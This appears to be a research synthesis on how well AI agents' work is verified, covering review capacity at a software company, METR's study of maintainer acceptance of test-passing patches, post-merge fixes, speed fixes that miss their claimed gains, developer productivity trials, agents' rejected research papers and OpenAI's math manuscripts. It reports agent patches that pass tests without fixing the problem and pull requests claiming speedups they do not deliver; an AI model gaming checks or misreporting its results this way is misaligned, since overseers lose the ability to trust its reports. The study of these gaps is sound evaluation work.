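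As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where firms used AI mainly to replace work, and employment held steady or grew where AI mainly assisted people. These findings fit the argument, but they don't measure whether anyone has become worse at checking. Simulated cases could replace some of the lost practice, perhaps with better feedback than a junior gets on the job. Catalini and colleagues support using simulations this way, though they point out that agents could automate any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly.

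The argument about juniors also conflicts with the paper's point that experts' pay may rise faster with experience than the time they save. Catalini and colleagues write this as w = w₀S^ζ, where S is experience and ζ is greater than 1. The cost of a check is then w₀ × t_fb × S^(ζ−1), which increases with experience. Losing experience would therefore make checks cheaper, whereas the missing junior loop argument requires them to become more expensive. The two arguments are compatible if pay rises because experts have become scarce. The paper mentions this possibility but doesn't work out what wages would be.

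### What the model leaves out

Catalini and colleagues present a theory and do not estimate m_A, m_H or s_v for any economy or firm. The values in the example above are illustrative. An estimate would need a representative list of tasks, with the cost of doing and checking each one. The tasks would also need weights, because the model counts every point on its line equally. A runaway-risk zone holding 40% of tasks would be much more alarming if it included bridge design than if it consisted of internal memos.

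The formulas also treat each task as either verifiable or not. The same supplier forecasts fall in the runaway-risk zone if B is $200 and in the safe zone if B is $250. Firms can instead check a fraction of the work. Reading 300 randomly chosen reports would take the analyst 900 hours instead of 30,000 and give a fair idea of how many are bad (a later section explains how to do this). Most of the bad reports would stay in use, but the manufacturer would know whether to trust the unread ones. Catalini and colleagues accept in their discussion that sampling is inevitable once agents produce enough work, but their equations don't include it.

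A more serious weakness is the assumption that human checking stays slow. The paper proves that the gap widens because m_A approaches 1 as K grows without limit, while experience limits m_H. But the proof holds feedback latency fixed. If the same computing power also produced tools that shortened the effective wait, c_H would fall too. For example, an agent might cut the analyst's three hours to twenty minutes by laying out the three figures on which a forecast depends. If latency fell in proportion to K, m_H would also approach 1. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools, so they don't regard the wait as fixed. Whether the gap widens depends on which cost falls faster, and that can't be determined from the model without data.

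### When checking is easier than producing

Many problems are hard to solve and easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is right. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification and give protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples. People who can confirm that such an answer is correct can use it safely without understanding how the agent found it.

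This is consistent with the figures at the start of this section. If an analyst needs twelve hours to write a supplier report and three to check one, checking takes a quarter of the time. But the check still costs 48 times as much as having an agent write the report. A firm cares about the price of a human check relative to the price of an agent's work, and agents can raise that ratio even if the work is no harder to check.

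The ratio improves if agents do the checking too. In the model, a firm pays the lower of the cost of a human check and ξ/K, where ξ is the computation a check needs, so automated checks become almost free as K grows. But Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks, so they multiply the rate of drift by a factor "much greater than 1". They do not estimate that factor, although their argument depends heavily on it. Their definitions also help their case, because they count successful automated checking as execution and never as verification.

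Software developers are already testing the use of agents to check code. Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which maintainers may merge or refuse, often after someone has reviewed it. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at a financial-technology startup, the researcher Monperrus argues that agent inspection will replace human code review. The paper also notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any, whereas GitHub's can approve them.

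*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that, among 3,109 pull requests, maintainers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors abandoned 35% of the AI-reviewed pull requests and 22% of the human-reviewed ones. In 60% of a sample of 98 closed pull requests with only AI reviews, less than about a third of the feedback was useful enough to act on. The difference in merge rates is weaker evidence against relying on AI review alone than the quality of the comments is, because maintainers may not have bothered to read changes they never wanted. In that case, the lack of human review didn't cause the rejections.

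### A company that doubled its output

The clearest data on review capacity come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave its staff AI coding tools without spending limits, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

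The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of that increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, adjusting for company-wide changes in each month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when to start using AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers did not appear to reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median size grew from 35 lines to 61.

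The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

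The company's engineers did more checking than before, although these percentages don't show it. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, 21% amounts to roughly 1.7 times as many commented reviews. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew much faster, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. It rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of the new.

The cost of producing code did not collapse, however. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. By April, it was about $19 per pull request, the price of 14 minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour. AI was writing far more of the code by then, so these figures don't show how the price of the same work changed. But a firm can run short of reviewers even while its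 agents still cost a significant amount.

Work that received a careful review also took longer to finish. After the target was announced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging or closing than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. The slowest tenth of all merged pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before the surge. The company's overall delays did shorten in early 2026, but mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

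### What flat revert rates show

If reviewers were missing serious faults, engineers might be expected to file more *reverts*, which are pull requests that remove an earlier change. Reverts instead declined slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks, after adjusting for how often they did each after other changes. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many changes that broke the product within days would probably have affected at least one of these measures.

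Slower or less visible damage might not lead to a revert. Engineers revert a change only after someone notices a fault and decides to remove the change rather than repair it. They have no reason to revert a feature that works but that no customer uses, or code that will take twice as long to modify next year. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and maintenance problems. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. He et al. had no records of which bugs these pull requests fixed, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

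The calculation also makes the revert rate look lower when a company is growing. It divides each month's reverts by that month's pull requests, but a revert in April may remove a change from February. If the number of pull requests has risen by half in between, the same rate of faulty changes produces a smaller percentage. Even a constant percentage means more reverts as the total grows, and the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use. AI-authored pull requests are less likely to be reverts, meaning changes that undo other work, but this finding doesn't show how often AI-written changes are themselves reverted later.

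Merge rates are an even weaker measure of quality. He and colleagues describe the rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The people and tools deciding what to merge also changed over that period. If review became more lenient, quality could fall even while the merge rate stayed the same.

### Review records in open-source projects

Recorded human review is even rarer in public code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review of any kind and another 22.7% had recorded reviews only from AI tools, so 84.1% had no recorded human review.

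Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. About 70% of agents' pull requests and 69% of people's had no recorded human review, which suggests that people don't neglect agents' work in particular. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The other comments may not reflect careful review either, because the study counted remarks as brief as "thanks" as human review.

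Review is far more common in other projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the contributor formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

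Lighter review may sometimes be sensible. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than core members. The paper suggests that these contributors may have chosen easy tasks. When people do review AI-written code, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no such increase at their own company, so the extra effort probably depends on the project and on who submits the work.

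Review records can also mislead by understating or overstating how much people checked. A developer may read every line an agent writes before submitting it and leave no record of having done so, particularly in a project with only one maintainer. Where agents act through people's accounts, as they did at the startup in *Who Approved This?*, an approval under an engineer's name is poor evidence that the engineer looked at the code.

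## Software that passes its checks: how much of it is useful

A review record shows who approved a change, but not whether the change was any good. Researchers can check this more directly for software than for most office work, by giving a finished change to another expert, running it again under controlled conditions or following it after the merge. Several groups have done this, mostly with code that agents wrote in 2025, and have measured the proxy gap.

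### Patches that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems, called issues, from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of the issue, and writes a patch. The patch counts as a success if it passes a set of automated tests. An agent that scores 60% may resolve fewer than 60% of such issues in practice, because a project's maintainers also care whether they can read the code, whether it follows their conventions and whether it breaks anything the tests don't cover.

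In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept such patches. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. Two came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 issues. The agents ran on five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grader had passed 265 of the patches, and METR included the other 31 to check whether the grader had failed any good ones.

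The maintainers worked in GitHub, as usual, and accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write any. That made the standard more lenient than the one these projects normally apply.

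Even so, the grader's scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates (standard error 2.7), after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were.

### Why the human patches matter

For that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches for the same set of issues, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To avoid blaming the agents for refusals that a good human patch could also have received, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The grader's scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

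Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. Let A be the percentage of issues for which an agent's patch passed the grader and M the percentage for which a maintainer also accepted it. Then

A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M/0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 23 and A about 58. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed, so the grader's false acceptance rate was about 61%. Since they accepted only 68% of the human patches, the fairer comparison is 39 out of 68, or 58%. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

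The division assumes that a strict or distracted maintainer rejects the same proportion of good patches whoever wrote them. It also depends on a small sample. Maintainers accepted 32 of 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 29 points. METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their projects' history, in which case 68% is too high and the true gap is somewhat smaller.

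A manufacturer that has a credit analyst check its agents' supplier reports could copy this method by slipping in older reports that experienced staff wrote and the purchasing department used without trouble. If the analyst rejected some of those too, her rejections of the agents' reports would partly reflect her own strictness.

METR also applied a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores were again roughly half of what the grader gave them, so disagreements over finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

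### What the maintainers objected to

The mildest reason for rejecting a patch was poor code quality, such as wordy code or not following the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue at all, even though it had passed the tests for that issue.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Acceptance barely rose with the next model, Claude Opus 4. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality, an improvement the acceptance rate doesn't capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker in this area than the Anthropic models.

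A rejected patch can still be useful if someone can repair it quickly. METR's *Research Update*, the August 2025 predecessor to this study, gives a rough idea of how much repair is needed. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

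The reviewers estimated that those four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours, so the agent may have saved about 50 minutes per patch, minus the time needed to find what is wrong. A count of accepted patches leaves out any such saving. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the pilot had much larger tasks and counted missing tests against the agent.

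METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt per issue and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The study covers a single benchmark and agent set-up, and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company using later models has reason to find out what share of its passing patches are unacceptable rather than assume it is half.

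### Is the gap growing?

From mid-2024 to late 2025, the grader's scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates. If developers train models against tests, a widening gap would be unsurprising, because the models would improve fastest at what tests measure. But METR considers the evidence that the gap is widening weak, and its other versions of the analysis support that judgment.

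| Version of the analysis | Average gap in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| No adjustment for human patches | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
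| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large in every row. Its growth in the main analysis is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the growth mostly disappears when METR leaves out GPT-5, one of only five models. In scikit-learn, the gap appears to have narrowed.

METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons, the measure it later used for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are unstable because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, but METR is confident that the grader's scores greatly overstate the horizon.

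### After the merge

Maintainers judge code before anyone has used it, so they can't catch faults that appear only in use. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) therefore looked at what happened to code after it was merged. It covered 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects and 5,044 by people in the same projects.

The researchers first searched for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, changed at least one of the same files and were merged within 30 days. Of the 4,505 agent pull requests they could observe for the full 30 days, 22.9% had such a follow-up. But two changes to the same file may be unrelated, so two of the researchers labelled 50 of these pairs by hand and a model judge assessed the rest. When the researchers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, 90% of the direct fixes it had identified were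 genuine. Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had a verified fix, so a count based on shared files alone would have been about five times the verified rate.

The researchers compared agents with people over the same months. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' merges and 2.34% of the people's, a difference of about 13 fixes for every 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

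This suggests that the agents' code was slightly worse, although both rates are probably too low because the method misses fixes that came after 30 days, touched only other files or were part of a larger change. A bias that affects only one group would be a bigger problem for this comparison. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes to agents' work, and an agent might fix within a day a fault that a person would leave for two months. Agents' code would then look worse partly because its faults were fixed sooner.

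The absence of a fix is poor evidence that the other 95% was useful, just as flat revert rates were poor evidence of usefulness at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Speed fixes that did not speed anything up

Some pull requests are meant to make software run faster, which is easy to measure. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 30 merged fixes of this kind written by agents. They rebuilt each program as it was before and after the change, and timed both versions on three sizes of workload, with 12 runs of each. They counted a fix as delivered if it made the program at least 5% faster on the largest workload, by a statistically clear margin, and achieved any specific speed-up claimed in the pull request.

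By this standard, 18 of the 30 fixes achieved the claimed speedup. Three made the program faster, but by less than claimed. The other nine showed no clear gain, and three of those made the program slower.

A reviewer could rarely have spotted a problem from the agents' own tests. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests ran on the old code, they passed even without the fix. One test in the wider collection allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that the old code completed in about 41 microseconds, so it would have failed only if the code had become more than 2,000 times slower.

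Qi and colleagues also generated new tests and found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed how the software behaved in ways their descriptions did not mention. One replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a faster method that missed keys inserted in descending order. The new method was 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's own test, and 4.8 times faster with 600 keys. A reviewer could not tell from the code alone how many keys users have, and therefore whether the fix was an improvement.

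Qi and colleagues' sample of 30 fixes was small and not random. They needed programs they could rebuild and run in isolation, which favoured small fixes whose gains vanish easily. They warn that the failure rate of nine in 30 may therefore be higher than the rate among merged speed fixes in general.

### Good work that the measures reject

Tests and merge decisions can also make agents' work look worse than it is. METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that the grader had failed and found valid patches for one of the 27 issues. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the main result, but METR had not selected those patches at random. In its 2026 audits, OpenAI also found faulty tests in SWE-bench. METR assumes in its main analysis that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the grader, so the gap would be smaller if the grader wrongly failed patches at a higher rate.

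A rejection by a real project is even harder to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 agent pull requests that projects had closed without merging. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate submission or an inactive discussion. The other 33.1% had no visible reason. Even if the agent was at fault in every unexplained case, its failures would account for 69% of the rejections.

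*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found a similar pattern in 326 bug fixes. The most common reason for closing one, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1% and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. Together with build and deployment failures, these technical faults account for about 39% of the closures. This is close to Peralta and colleagues' figure, but both groups drew on the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

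Counting merges can also overstate agents' contribution. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 15.4% were merged only after a reviewer requested revisions or corrected the code.

Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones in five projects, which merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Another person approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. With that approval, the merge rates were almost identical, at 95% and 96%. Without it, the projects still merged 61% of the human pull requests but only 12% of the agent ones, mainly because people merged their own work.

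In one of those projects, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code that, according to its description, put the same results into a model's prompt twice. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved it, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening the request. The two deletions had the same value, but a merge rate would count the first as a failure and the second as a success.

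Projects sometimes reject real improvements too. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 speed fixes that projects had rejected. Six achieved at least half of the claimed speed-up, but thirteen achieved none, so many of the rejections were probably sensible. The researchers tested these fixes less thoroughly than the merged ones, so comparing the two success rates doesn't show how well maintainers choose.

### From written code to software in use

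Even a correct, welcome change has little value until it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) linked the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers to records of their AI tool use. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases, the versions that projects publish for people to use, rose by only about 30%.

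Demirer and colleagues think the smaller effect reflects the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other, and a value this far below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A standard formula shows how strong the effect is. If AI effort X and human effort H matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives the output

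Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When AI effort (X) and human effort (H) are both 1, output is 1. If X rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it to only 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but output would have a ceiling with any weights. Projects can get past this ceiling by adding human effort or by changing how they work so that AI takes over some of what people do. Skipping human review, as the company in He and colleagues' study increasingly did, is one such change, though it may put faulty code into the release.

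The number of releases is still a proxy. A project that publishes a new version every three months may put twice as many improvements into each one without changing the count. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen moderately but total usage had not risen. Total usage is closer to a measure of value, and this result suggests that 180% more code did not mean 180% more useful software. But total usage may understate the gain, because people have limited time for apps, so a better app may simply replace a worse one. The marketplaces also exclude the software that companies write for themselves.

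### Developers' sense of their own speed

Many companies judge coding tools by asking developers how much time they save. METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust the answers. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but thought it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgement remains more relevant because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

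METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, February 2026) reports that the results are an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on productivity. It estimates that returning developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited developers needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and Bowley warns against some online posts' claim that METR found an 18% productivity gain.

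The main difficulty was that some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose AI shortens half of all tasks by 30% and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 15%. If developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, it helps with only a third of those that remain, and the measured saving falls to 10%. This explanation fits a reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), which estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

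Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time one task takes no longer shows how much they produce in a day. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw figures. A speedup is plausible, but the experiment can't establish its size.

Even an accurate measure of speed would not show how much the extra work is worth. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, they reported a median threefold change in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold change in the value of their work. One likely reason is that AI makes it quick enough to do things that were previously not worth the time, such as building a dashboard that few people will open. However, both figures are self-reported, and the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about whether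 AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

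## Research and office work, where no test suite exists

Nobody can run a research paper or a supplier report to see whether it works, the way an engineer can time a speed fix. The usual proxy for its value is a reader's opinion, so studies of agents' research and office work depend heavily on who the reader is and what question they are asked.

### Two research papers and their original authors

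Scientific conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2, an AI system that writes research papers, submitted three of its manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust such results. First, peer review is noisy. When two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Second, developers can generate many papers cheaply and mention only those that were accepted.

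Kirgis and colleagues instead ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave an agent the central question of each. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data differ from their training data.

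The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, including debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result. The researchers intervened only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

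The original authors rejected both papers and found problems that a test of the code would not have revealed. On a scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the logic of the paper on tables. The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal would, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its main traits by hand, that it barely justified its small training set and that one of its measures might be circular. He also thought it had made some choices after seeing the results. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and both papers broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have turned them away without a review.

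The agents had warnings. Each could send its draft to a copy of the model that saw only the finished document, and this AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, including that six failed statistics don't prove there is nothing to find. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI review tools, after it recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents spent less than half of their model budgets, so they had money left for better experiments.

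Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer's agreement with experts on two bad papers doesn't show that it can replace the experts, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with them just as well.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The graders are co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They graded only two papers, although a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures. As with the rejected patches, some of the work may still have been useful. For example, the persona agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the reviewers thought was potentially interesting.

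The manufacturer could test its agents the same way. It could have them investigate a supplier that a credit analyst has just investigated, without access to her report, and then ask her to grade theirs.

### What research systems disclose

Most readers haven't spent months on a paper's question, so they depend on what its authors let them inspect. Ding and colleagues recorded what the developers of 24 working research systems had made public. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. Seeds are the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and traces are step-by-step records of what it did. Someone who reruns the code without them may get a different result and be unable to tell whether chance explains the difference. The developers of 67% of the systems disclosed how they chose which results to report, and the developers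 of 38% reported a method of checking whether those results were new.

The two figures of 38% are not equally reliable. A second person relabelled ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of labels for released materials, but on only 60% for novelty checks and for the selection of results. The second person read only abstracts, which often omit such details, so the disagreement doesn't prove the first person wrong. Ding and colleagues treat the less consistent figures as rough. With only 24 systems, changing one label would move a figure by about four percentage points.

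Even a perfectly accurate audit of this kind would measure openness, not quality. Disclosure makes work easier to verify, but someone still has to verify it. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study provided code for all their results and still wrote papers that experts rejected.

A novelty check may not reveal much about value either. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which experts compared research ideas from an AI agent and from human researchers, without knowing which were which, and rated the agent's as more novel. When Si and colleagues had people carry out ideas of both kinds in a follow-up, those that had looked highly novel did not hold up. A panel that rates proposals is predicting how the research will turn out, much as a supplier report is a prediction about whether a company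 will survive.

Nine of the 24 systems seem to check themselves by using the results of one experiment to decide on the next. In seven of these, an internal score or an automated reviewer triggered the next step. For the eighth, the released material contained no evidence of the feedback its developers described. Only the ninth used an outside measurement to choose the next step, and it was a materials-science system from 2020, before agents based on language models existed.

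### Proofs with and without a machine check

Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof assistant can check a formal proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that each result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean version and still depend on a person reading the argument.

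To check a formalised result, a reader mainly has to compare the Lean statement with the manuscript's claim, which is usually much quicker than checking every step of the proof. If the result isn't formalised, a specialist has to follow the whole argument, because one wrong step may invalidate it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the unformalised results may contain errors. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it had written of ten earlier research problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

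The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it has revised 14 others. Those 17 make up 2.4% of the collection, but this isn't an error rate, because some of the revisions may only have clarified a condition and nobody knows how many errors remain.

Selecting which results to publish also affects those with and without formal proofs differently. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. A valid formal proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. Without one, choosing the most impressive results from thousands of attempts can favour arguments that contain a hidden mistake, because a false proof of a famous conjecture looks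 more significant than a correct proof of a minor one. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which developers who submit papers for peer review don't have to do. However, dividing the 372 families by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because a family is not the same as a problem.

The proof checker Lean can't determine whether a result is new or whether mathematicians will find it useful. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about its October release has not endorsed the findings. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a much smaller release in August, in which all ten results had Lean proofs. Some of the October results still lack formal proofs, although OpenAI plans to add more.

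### Client acceptance and expert preference

Office work can rarely be formally proved correct, but there is usually a customer who can judge whether it is acceptable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark based on whether a customer would accept an agent's work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the hiring site Upwork had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings and data analyses. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects for which most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

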